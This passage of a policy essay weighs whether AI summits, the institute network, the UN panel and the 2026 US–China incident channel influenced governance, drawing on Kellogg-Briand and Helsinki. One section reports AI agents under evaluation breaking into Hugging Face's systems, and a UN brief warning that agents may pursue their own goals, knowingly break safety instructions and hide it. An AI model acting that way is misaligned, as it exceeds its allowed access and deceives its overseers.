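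The published lessons are mostly about how to test. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), traditional methods could not capture the behaviour of agents, and small changes in test design could significantly alter the results. Two governments unaware of this could test the same model in slightly different ways, reach opposite conclusions and suspect each other of bad faith.

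The United States missed both 2025 exercises. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* list the same nine participants, every member except the United States. Work on the language tests may have started before Trump took office, so the American absence from that exercise could have had other causes, but by July the absence looked more like a choice.

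### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name days after the Paris summit. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call theirs AI safety institutes.

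The names alone are weak evidence, because AISI kept testing leading models for dangerous abilities after 2025 and CAISI gained more access to unreleased models than its predecessor had. The American explanation for staying in the network is more revealing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives CAISI's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and helping to "counter authoritarian influence". It credits CAISI with founding the network, although the network began about seven months before the centre took that name, and says CAISI will keep advocating for American interests there.

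The same administration that stopped supporting the safety report hosted the San Diego meeting and kept its seat in the network. Unlike the report, which had a Chinese nominee and warned about loss of control, the network had no Chinese member, and its members were turning to measurement, which American companies can use to sell their products abroad. No public document shows that the United States demanded the network's new name, but its conduct resembles its choice to sign at New Delhi after refusing in Paris.

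This is some evidence that a joint safety project can become a tool of national competition. But it doesn't fit the cover view well, because the American government openly stated its competitive purpose.

### What the network's guidance leaves out

Members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should have a clear objective, let others repeat their work, report uncertainty and test in several languages, which is mostly sound scientific practice. Harm had been the stated reason for having a network a year earlier, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members did not agree on whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being measured could lead to real-world harm.

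In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how outside testers should choose existing tests, get a model to perform at its best, and check automatic grading against human judgement.

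The guidance excludes most of the tests that bear directly on severe risks. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 worried about models inclined to evade human oversight, but the guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The ministers also worried about models that help people make weapons, but the guidance leaves out "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with a model and what they can do with, say, an internet search. It also excludes tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

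So far, the network's members have agreed on how to measure a model's abilities but not on how to tell whether it is dangerous. This gap could have innocent explanations. Automated tests are the cheapest way for a new tester to start, and the document refers readers to existing guidance on agents and uplift studies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will receive particular attention next. If the members publish serious guidance on agents before the Geneva summit, it will look as though they were just taking the topics in order.

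### How the two score

| Test | Safety report | Institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Still exists | Yes | Yes |
| Still studies severe risks | Yes, more directly than in 2025 | Partly |
| Still includes the main AI powers | China only | United States only, as at its launch |
| Still affects decisions | No clear case | No clear case |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the channel view. Until the winter of 2025–26, the United States and China each had a nominee reading drafts of the same report on severe risks. Now neither the report nor the institute network includes both governments, and the report, which lost a member, was the more focused on safety of the two.

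The summits are a fair test of whether the report influenced decisions, because each edition was timed to inform one. The ministers responsible for AI in France and Britain, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, jointly introduced the January 2025 edition and wrote that "safety brings trust". Within weeks France issued a declaration that described no severe risk, and Britain refused to sign it for other reasons. In the 2026 edition India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the attention to dangerous-capability thresholds and called global risk management "immature". The draft of the New Delhi declaration dates from a week after that edition was published, and the final text contains neither thresholds nor the word "risk". The report probably had little effect on harder choices if it could not influence declarations issued by governments whose own ministers had endorsed it.

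That test may be too narrow, since officials can read a report and use it years later in a regulation that does not cite it. The network could plausibly have this kind of influence in Europe, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires valid and reproducible evaluations, and the network's guidance describes how to produce them.

Government testing does affect model releases, but governments have done that testing without the network. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave only "trusted partners" early access to GPT-5.6, because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Both were decisions by one government about companies in its own country, and joint institutions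 had no visible part in them.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN scientific panel and global dialogue that the Paris participants supported both now exist. The summits deserve little credit for them, because UN members had already agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, five months before Paris.

The panel has 40 experts from all regions and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July 2026 it released a preliminary report on seven subjects, from the economy and human rights to security and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Five days later, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, where governments, companies, academics and campaigners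 had two days to discuss how to regulate AI. A UN preview carried by Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), also used the phrase "catastrophic harm". Scientists and press officers at the UN were therefore using language that governments had dropped from their summit declarations, but governments had not agreed to it.

Although the panel had seven subjects to cover and could easily have neglected severe risks, its first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes three conditions that can lead to loss of control: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability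 to pursue it, and surroundings that permit it. The panel found all three in the incident. It warned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done, but it did not predict that a severe loss of control would follow.

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China are both permanent members. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said more plainly than any summit declaration had that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race.

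The UN panel passes two of the same four tests, since it exists and studies severe risks. Its effect on decisions can't be judged this early. The General Assembly created it on behalf of all UN members, including the United States and China, but American support is doubtful because the US government rejects global AI governance. A Brookings briefing on the summer's AI meetings, by Tanner and colleagues, describes a widening divide between the United States and China.

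The panel could also weaken the safety report. Bengio's team narrowed the report so that the two would complement each other, but the panel's first brief dealt with one of the report's central subjects. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so a British government looking for savings might ask why it should pay for a second assessment led by the same scientist. Keeping both has advantages, because the safety report does not need a UN mandate and the panel does not need British staff. But a government that distrusts Bengio's judgement about catastrophic risk can dismiss both.

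## Whether the summits led to the US–China talks of 2026

The United States no longer has a nominee on the safety report's panel, and China never joined the institute network, so neither project brings the two governments together. They have been talking directly instead, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. If the summit declarations helped bring about these talks, that may be the declarations' most important effect, because these two governments lead the competition.

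### From Woodside to Washington

The bilateral talks began at almost the same time as the summits. On 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials did so in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Biden was president.

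Biden and Xi did agree on one point in Lima that November, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The step was modest because the United States had already adopted that policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the leaders provided no way to check compliance. But it dealt with a military use of AI, which governments had kept out of the summit texts.

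Under Donald Trump, discussion of AI moved into the trade talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, where they discussed a "Board of Trade" to handle selected trade issues. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits the Beijing meeting and a later one in Washington with an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, along with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. The specific arrangements on AI were made at the Washington meeting.

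Before that meeting, AI was one item among many. In late August, about 40 Chinese and American participants met in Beijing for a "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with people from outside government. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), participants called for more cooperation in areas including AI, healthcare and food security.

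On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the United States was willing to discuss shared risks at talks that weekend. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* for the Associated Press. By the end of the week, Trump and Xi had agreed to the mechanism.

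China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, but the 2026 talks had different leaders and a different institutional arrangement, so they look more like a new start than a continuation.

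### What they agreed about incidents

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the Washington agreement, which differ in wording. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also promised a communication channel for incidents.

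The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the State Council did not use it. The name itself is unimportant, but agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder, and a disagreement about that could make the channel useless when someone needs it.

Bessent wanted each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

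The fullest account of what remained to be settled comes from the Chinese side, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian only that time had been short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. In Yuyuan Tantian's own view, the two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if a government failed to report.

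Finally, the account suggested putting AI governance in a broader framework, with China participating fully and more countries having a say. The account has links to the state, so these ideas may reflect official thinking, but it did not attribute them to the negotiators. If the two governments agreed on a penalty for failing to report, reporting would be a firmer obligation than any they have accepted in a summit declaration.

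### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

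The leaders met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He presented this as a major achievement. The agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent referred in the same sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second phrase would exclude much of what armed forces do.

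The Chinese account is more general. In *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" is not in the Chinese account or the Reuters report of Bessent's interview. Until either government publishes a text, the safest reading is that the leaders agreed on a principle.

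It is uncertain whether the separate AI dialogue took place in November. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting does not mention a session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. If officials met, agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident would be a better sign of progress than another statement about human control.

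### Looking for a link to the summits

Supporters of the channel view can point to several similarities with the earlier summits. Bessent's phrase "shared risks" is close to "risks of shared concern", which governments put on the Bletchley agenda. His plan to compare methods of testing models before release is similar to the Bletchley session on testing, which China did not attend. Yuyuan Tantian's call to define major risks resembles the work on thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul but never visibly finished.

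These resemblances don't show that the negotiators borrowed anything from the summits. Two governments worried about the same technology would probably talk about shared risks even if neither had attended the Bletchley summit. The phrase about human control, which Xi used in both Washington and Shenzhen, also predates the summits. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023 about two weeks before Bletchley, called for AI to remain under human control.

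The summits are even less likely to have led to the military agreement, because their declarations do not cover military AI. The bilateral nuclear statement of 2024 is a much closer precedent.

Neither government mentioned an AI summit or the safety report in the sentences announcing their dialogue, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them either. This is only weak evidence against a link, because official announcements are short and the Trump administration, which had rejected global governance of AI and stopped supporting the report, would have been unlikely to credit either one. Briefing papers or negotiators' memoirs would be much better evidence, but they may not become public for years.

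The people in charge were different. Kamala Harris and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, represented their countries at Bletchley, while Bessent and He Lifeng led the talks in New York. Less senior officials and outside advisers could have worked on both. Wu's ministry also took part in the Geneva talks in 2024, but those talks had lapsed by the time Trump returned to office.

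The best case for a link therefore concerns the first round. By inviting China to Bletchley, Britain gave Beijing and Washington a chance to endorse the same sentence about catastrophic harm just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. That may have made AI easier to raise at their meeting. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas that year. Even if Bletchley helped start the Geneva talks, that would not show that Geneva led to the 2026 agreement.

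An indirect influence is more plausible. The United States announced its AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and the institute's successor now tests unreleased models. American officials can offer to compare testing methods with China partly because they have spent three years developing some. But Washington built that capacity mainly through its own agreements with American companies, and it might have done so without a summit.

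### Incidents, new models and trade

The events of 2026 explain the content of the agreement better than the declarations do. In April Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities, and over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yuyuan Tantian described the channel as a first step towards handling models that get out of control or escape, while Bessent was concerned with incidents that threaten national security. A warning system is an obvious response to both concerns, and both governments could have thought of it without a summit text.

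Warnings from AI companies added to the pressure. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. Shortly before the leaders met, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats. ABC News reported that such remarks helped set the stage for the Washington meeting, where Altman attended the state dinner. The incident channel resembles OpenAI's proposal at least as closely as it resembles anything from Bletchley, though Bessent had made his own proposal at about the same time.

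Trade bargaining explains the timing and the forum. Bessent and He were already preparing a leaders' meeting, and both governments wanted results to announce from it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a package that also covered coal purchases, rare earths and communication between the two militaries. The incident channel was easy to add to such a package because it required no concessions on chips, tariffs or AI models from either side.

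This also makes the channel vulnerable. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, AI officials may lose the meetings in which they have been talking. A dialogue with its own staff and schedule would be more likely to survive a tariff dispute. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The bilateral talks may instead influence the summits. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. Governments at Geneva in 2027 could propose a wider version, and the United States and China would find it hard to call the idea unworkable. Such a proposal would help supporters of the channel view in future, but it would not show that the earlier declarations produced the mechanism.

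### Rival groupings

While discussing shared risks, the United States and China were also building separate groups of partners. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as its headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. By July 2026 the organization had 29 signatories.

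Li's warning has some basis, since most countries have little advanced computing power and American export rules have restricted what many of them can buy. But a Shanghai-based organization set up to solve that problem would also give Beijing a say in standards, training and the choice of suppliers. A developing country might get useful help from it while China gained customers and votes. China's calls for cooperation would then be sincere while also serving its national position.

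The American groupings appeal to cooperation among trusted partners. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and other countries to secure the supply of everything from minerals to finished chips. Its members promise to invest together and to depend less on suppliers that could put pressure on them, which in practice means mainly China.

The AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States signed with India in the week of the New Delhi summit, applied the same approach to regulation. It promised India investment and access to technology, and gave the United States a better chance that India's very large market would use American systems under rules American companies could accept.

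Within days, India thus endorsed a declaration with China and joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement meant to counter China. Supporters of the cover view could cite this as a clear example of saying one thing and doing another. However, India did both in public at the same event, and there is no sign that the declaration made Pax Silica easier to join. India also had other reasons to find the agreement attractive.

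These groupings cause a different problem for the channel view. Shaffer and Pollack found that governments often take a dispute to whichever forum suits them, and the United States and China now each have a forum in which the other has no say. Members may still attend the summits and sign declarations. But if they use the rival groups to settle the questions that matter to them, such as who supplies chips and whose standards apply, a common forum will have less to decide.

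### Handling incidents without limiting development

Governments can set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other without limiting what they or their companies may build, how powerful it may be, or how fast they may proceed. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue that covers testing and incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development.

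Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC meeting, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Three days before the two men met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the two countries' improved relations. The leaders still agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

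Bessent saw no contradiction. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that rivals can share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

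An incident channel could even make governments more comfortable with competition. If each expects a warning before the other's runaway model does serious damage, it may worry less about letting its own companies move fast. This extends the cover argument, because the channel would reduce one of the dangers of competing as well as the criticism. That is only a possibility, and the world is still safer with such a channel, because without one a government could mistake a rogue agent for an enemy attack.

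Nuclear history shows that agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war can come years before agreements to limit weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and under water, but they did not limit the number of their strategic missiles until 1972, and the Soviet arsenal grew enormously in between. The talks that produced those limits also led to a 1971 agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Talks about accidents and talks about limits can therefore support each other if both governments want limits.

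In his article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Even a shared minimum would restrict companies in a way that an alert after the event does not. It would also be easier to agree on than a limit on computing power, because the governments would not have to settle who is ahead. Bessent's offer to compare testing methods is a start, but each government could learn about the other's tests and still let its companies release whatever they liked.

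## Weak agreements later used as leverage: Kellogg-Briand and Helsinki

The oldest summit declaration is three years old, so the argument that the declarations will help limit AI later has to rely mainly on history. The obvious precedents are the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In both, governments made sweeping promises that nobody could enforce, and others later used those promises against them.

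### A treaty with no means of enforcement

The Kellogg-Briand Pact was a treaty ratified by all 15 of its signatories, though people often group it with declarations. The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), contains only two substantive articles. In the first, governments renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and in the second they agreed to settle every dispute peacefully. They did not define war or create a court or inspectors. The closest they came to a penalty was a line in the preamble that a signatory that went to war should lose the treaty's benefits. On Abbott and Snidal's three measures, the Pact was strong on obligation, which the AI declarations lack, and weak on precision and outside authority.

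The US Senate approved the Kellogg-Briand Pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929 and debated a bill to build warships the same week, Time reported. On 5 February the Senate passed the bill, which provided for fifteen light cruisers and an aircraft carrier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From February 4 to March 3* (1929). Senator Carter Glass thought the Pact was not "worth a postage stamp" but that defeating it would be a "psychological mistake".

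This looks like what the cover view predicts. But the newspaper report that quoted Glass, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, forecast a determined fight over the cruisers because the Senate had just approved the Pact. If that was right, the Pact gave the bill's opponents an argument, though they still lacked the votes to stop it.

### From Manchuria to Nuremberg

In September 1931 the Japanese army blamed Chinese nationalists for an explosion on a railway near Mukden and invaded Manchuria. American diplomats urged the League of Nations to enforce the Pact, without success. Early in 1932, in a note reproduced on ibiblio, Secretary of State Henry Stimson told Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any situation brought about by breaking the Pact. This policy became known as the Stimson Doctrine. The League's Assembly unanimously adopted similar wording that March.

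The doctrine did not help China at the time. *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, a history by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, calls it "incredibly ineffectual". Japan kept Manchuria, attacked Shanghai and walked out of the League.

The ban may even have backfired by giving governments a reason to fight without calling it war, as the historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Shifting Meaning of War and Peace* (Humanity). In 1931, for example, Japan fought China without declaring war and called the fighting an incident. This resembles the cover view, since a promise of peace changed how governments described their conduct more than the conduct itself.

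The Pact became more useful once powerful governments wanted to act on it. Traditional international law required neutral countries to treat both sides in a war alike, which made it hard for the United States to arm Britain against Germany. In 1940 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht argued that the Pact had removed the basis for this rule, because one side was now fighting illegally. US Attorney General Robert Jackson used the argument in 1941 to defend the Lend-Lease Act, under which the United States supplied the Allies.

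After the war, the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg for crimes against peace, meaning planning or waging aggressive war. The prosecution based this charge mainly on the Pact. The defence replied that nobody can be punished for an act that was not a crime when it was committed, and that no government had defined aggressive war, set a penalty for it or created a court to try it. Hermann Jahrreiss, who represented General Alfred Jodl, led the most sustained attack on the charge, according to the legal scholar Kirsten Sellars.

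The Tribunal rejected the objection. In the judgment, which the French history site PHDN reproduces, the judges said the defendants must have known they were defying treaties Germany had signed. They added that the Pact bound 63 nations, including Germany, Italy and Japan, when war broke out in 1939. They also pointed out that the Hague Convention on land warfare, like the Pact, specified no crime, sentence or court, yet military tribunals had for many years punished people for violating it.

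A prosecutor could not use the Bletchley Declaration in this way, because it is not binding. The judges' point about knowledge is easier to apply to it. After a disaster caused by frontier AI, critics could quote the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm to show that governments had known of the danger. That would damage ministers politically, but only after the harm was done.

### Whether the Pact reduced conquest

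Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro go much further in *The Internationalists* (2017), arguing that the Pact began a change that made conquest rare. As evidence, they compiled a list of more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014 and identified those that involved force.

They summarize the results in their reply to critics in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019). Before 1928 there were on average 1.21 conquests a year, and conquerors took about 295,000 square kilometres annually. After 1948 the averages fell to 0.26 conquests and about 15,000 square kilometres a year, a 95 per cent drop in area. Conquest declined only slightly between 1929 and 1948, but other states treated most of those seizures as illegal, and nearly all were reversed after the Second World War.

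Hathaway and Shapiro think non-recognition explains much of the change. If other states refuse to accept a conquest, the conqueror has trouble selling the territory's resources or even getting mail delivered there, so the conqueror gains less. But Japan held Manchuria for more than a decade despite non-recognition. A historian writing for History News Network objected that conquered land was returned only because the Second World War forced its return.

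The choice of 1928 as a dividing line is also open to challenge. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in *Humanity*, Mulder points out that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921. He counts 21 transfers or exchanges of territory between then and April 1928, only two of which involved force. Those two covered about 2,850 square kilometres, or roughly 400 a year, which is far below even the post-1948 average. Hathaway and Shapiro's first period is so long that it hides this low rate. Mulder gives the League at least as much credit as the Pact and argues that economic integration had made conquest less attractive. He also thinks the great powers signed because the Pact protected territory they had already conquered, which fits the reflection view. However, the seven quiet years followed a world war and could have been only a lull, and conquest returned in the 1930s.

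John Mueller, a political scientist, traces the change to the First World War, which he thinks had already made war unacceptable to most people in developed countries. He argues that the Pact recorded an existing norm and that history would have gone much the same way without it. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that governments would probably have restricted war in some other way, but reply that Stimson explicitly based his policy on the Pact and that such a quick change in the law is hard to explain without it. They agree with another critic, Daniel Gorman, that it took the Second World War to make the ban effective.

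Later data raise doubts about how far conquest declined. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to seize parts of countries remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Governments now tend to take small, thinly populated and undefended areas and try to avoid a war. Altman concludes that conquest declined because war did, and that most of the evidence that the norm against taking territory had an independent effect does not hold up in the new data.

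The record shows that officials and judges used the Pact to justify non-recognition, aid to the Allies and the Nuremberg charge. It is much less certain that the Pact made conquest rarer. Each use also depended on governments that had their own reasons to act, and the Nuremberg charge also required the Allies to win the war.

### The bargain at Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act is closer to a summit declaration because it was never legally binding. Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, adopted it on 1 August 1975. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) states that it is not eligible for registration under the UN Charter's article on treaties.

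The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war frontiers, and it got a promise to treat them as inviolable. Pleased with this, Eastern leaders agreed in return to a long list of rights, according to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, part of a history textbook. Western governments wanted easier travel, family visits and access to information, which made up "Basket 3" of the negotiations. A US government paper in the Ford Library says these subjects reached the agenda only because the United States, its allies and neutral states pushed for them.

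Principle VII of the Helsinki Final Act commits governments to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirms that individuals have a right "to know and act upon" their rights. Soviet negotiators had some protection from this in Principle VI, where all states promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and in Principle I, where they recognized each state's right to determine its own laws. The introduction to the section on human contacts also says the states concerned must settle such matters "under mutually acceptable conditions". These clauses served the same purpose as "national circumstances" in the Bletchley Declaration, so permissive wording does not by itself make a text useless to critics.

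The Helsinki provisions on human contacts were more specific than anything in the AI declarations. Governments said they would favourably consider requests to visit relatives abroad, give urgent cases priority and keep fees moderate. If officials refused to let a family reunite, the family could apply again and have the case reconsidered at reasonably short intervals. Applying was not supposed to affect anyone's rights. A Soviet citizen who lost a job after asking to emigrate could therefore point to the sentence that officials had ignored.

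Governments also promised to publish the text in their own countries and make it as widely known as possible. The Eastern governments did publish it, and people began petitioning for the rights it described, according to World History Commons, an educational archive.

### Monitoring groups and review meetings

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence of broken promises, such as the mistreatment of political prisoners and refusals to let people emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed the Helsinki Final Act. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia set up similar groups. In Prague, more than 240 people signed Charter 77, which asked the Czechoslovak government to respect rights it had already accepted. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its first spokesmen.

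Charter 77 cited the Final Act and two UN human rights covenants, treaties that had become binding in Czechoslovakia in 1976. Some of the leverage usually credited to Helsinki therefore came from binding law. Campaigners who want to hold governments to the Bletchley text have no equivalent treaty on frontier AI to cite alongside it.

Both governments responded with arrests. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov in 1978 to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile, and Havel went to prison in 1979. The Moscow group disbanded in 1982, when only three of its members in the Soviet Union were still free. An observer that year could reasonably have called the Final Act a failure.

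The review meetings kept human rights under discussion abroad. At Helsinki, governments had agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 for a "thorough exchange of views" on how they had carried out the agreement. That gave Western diplomats a continuing reason to raise individual cases. The Belgrade meeting ended in March 1978 with a short document that did not mention human rights, but governments agreed to meet again in Madrid. The Madrid meeting began in November 1980 and lasted almost three years, through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. Its final document was more detailed on religious freedom and trade unions, and it scheduled further meetings on human rights and military security.

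By the Vienna meeting, which ran from November 1986 to January 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and wanted better relations with the West. His government proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments delayed agreeing while they pressed for the release of prisoners and easier emigration. In the final document, governments made more precise promises about the right to leave one's country and agreed to answer one another's questions about individual cases.

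### How much Helsinki contributed to the end of communist rule

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues that the Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He says the Act changed the agenda of East–West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. Dissidents supplied evidence of violations to Western governments, which raised it with the governments that had publicly accepted the norms. This is close to rhetorical entrapment, although much of the pressure began with citizens.

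The timing supports part of his account. The Moscow group formed less than a year after the Final Act and based its name and work on the agreement. It is much harder to show that such groups brought down governments. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the arms race was expensive, and Gorbachev decided not to use troops to save communist governments in 1989. A critic can reasonably say that human rights pressure had little effect until a leader came to power who wanted reform for other reasons.

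Comparing countries also weakens the strong version of the argument. Romania signed the same text as Poland and Hungary, but its government gave up power only after a violent uprising. Albania was the one European state that stayed out of the conference in 1975, and its communist government also fell, though later than the others. Events in neighbouring countries may therefore have mattered more than whether Albania had signed.

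Supporters of Thomas can accept all this and still argue that the Helsinki Final Act mattered, less by causing the crisis of 1989 than by preparing people to make use of it. Havel and other signatories of Charter 77 were ready to negotiate when the Czechoslovak government lost control, and Havel became president that December.

### From notices of manoeuvres to limits on tanks

The military provisions are a closer parallel to limits on AI, because they began with voluntary notice and led to a cap on weapons. At Helsinki, governments agreed to tell one another in advance about large manoeuvres, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion, and described this notice as voluntary. In Madrid they scheduled a conference on stronger measures, which produced the Stockholm Document in 1986. During the Vienna meeting, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed on terms for negotiating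 limits on their forces, and in November 1990 they signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Conventional forces treaty, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Non-binding, with voluntary notice | Politically binding, but not a treaty | Treaty |
| Notice of manoeuvres | Above 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Not its subject |
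| Foreign observers | At the host's choice | Compulsory invitations from 17,000 troops | Not its subject |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | Regular inspections of forces and of weapons destruction |
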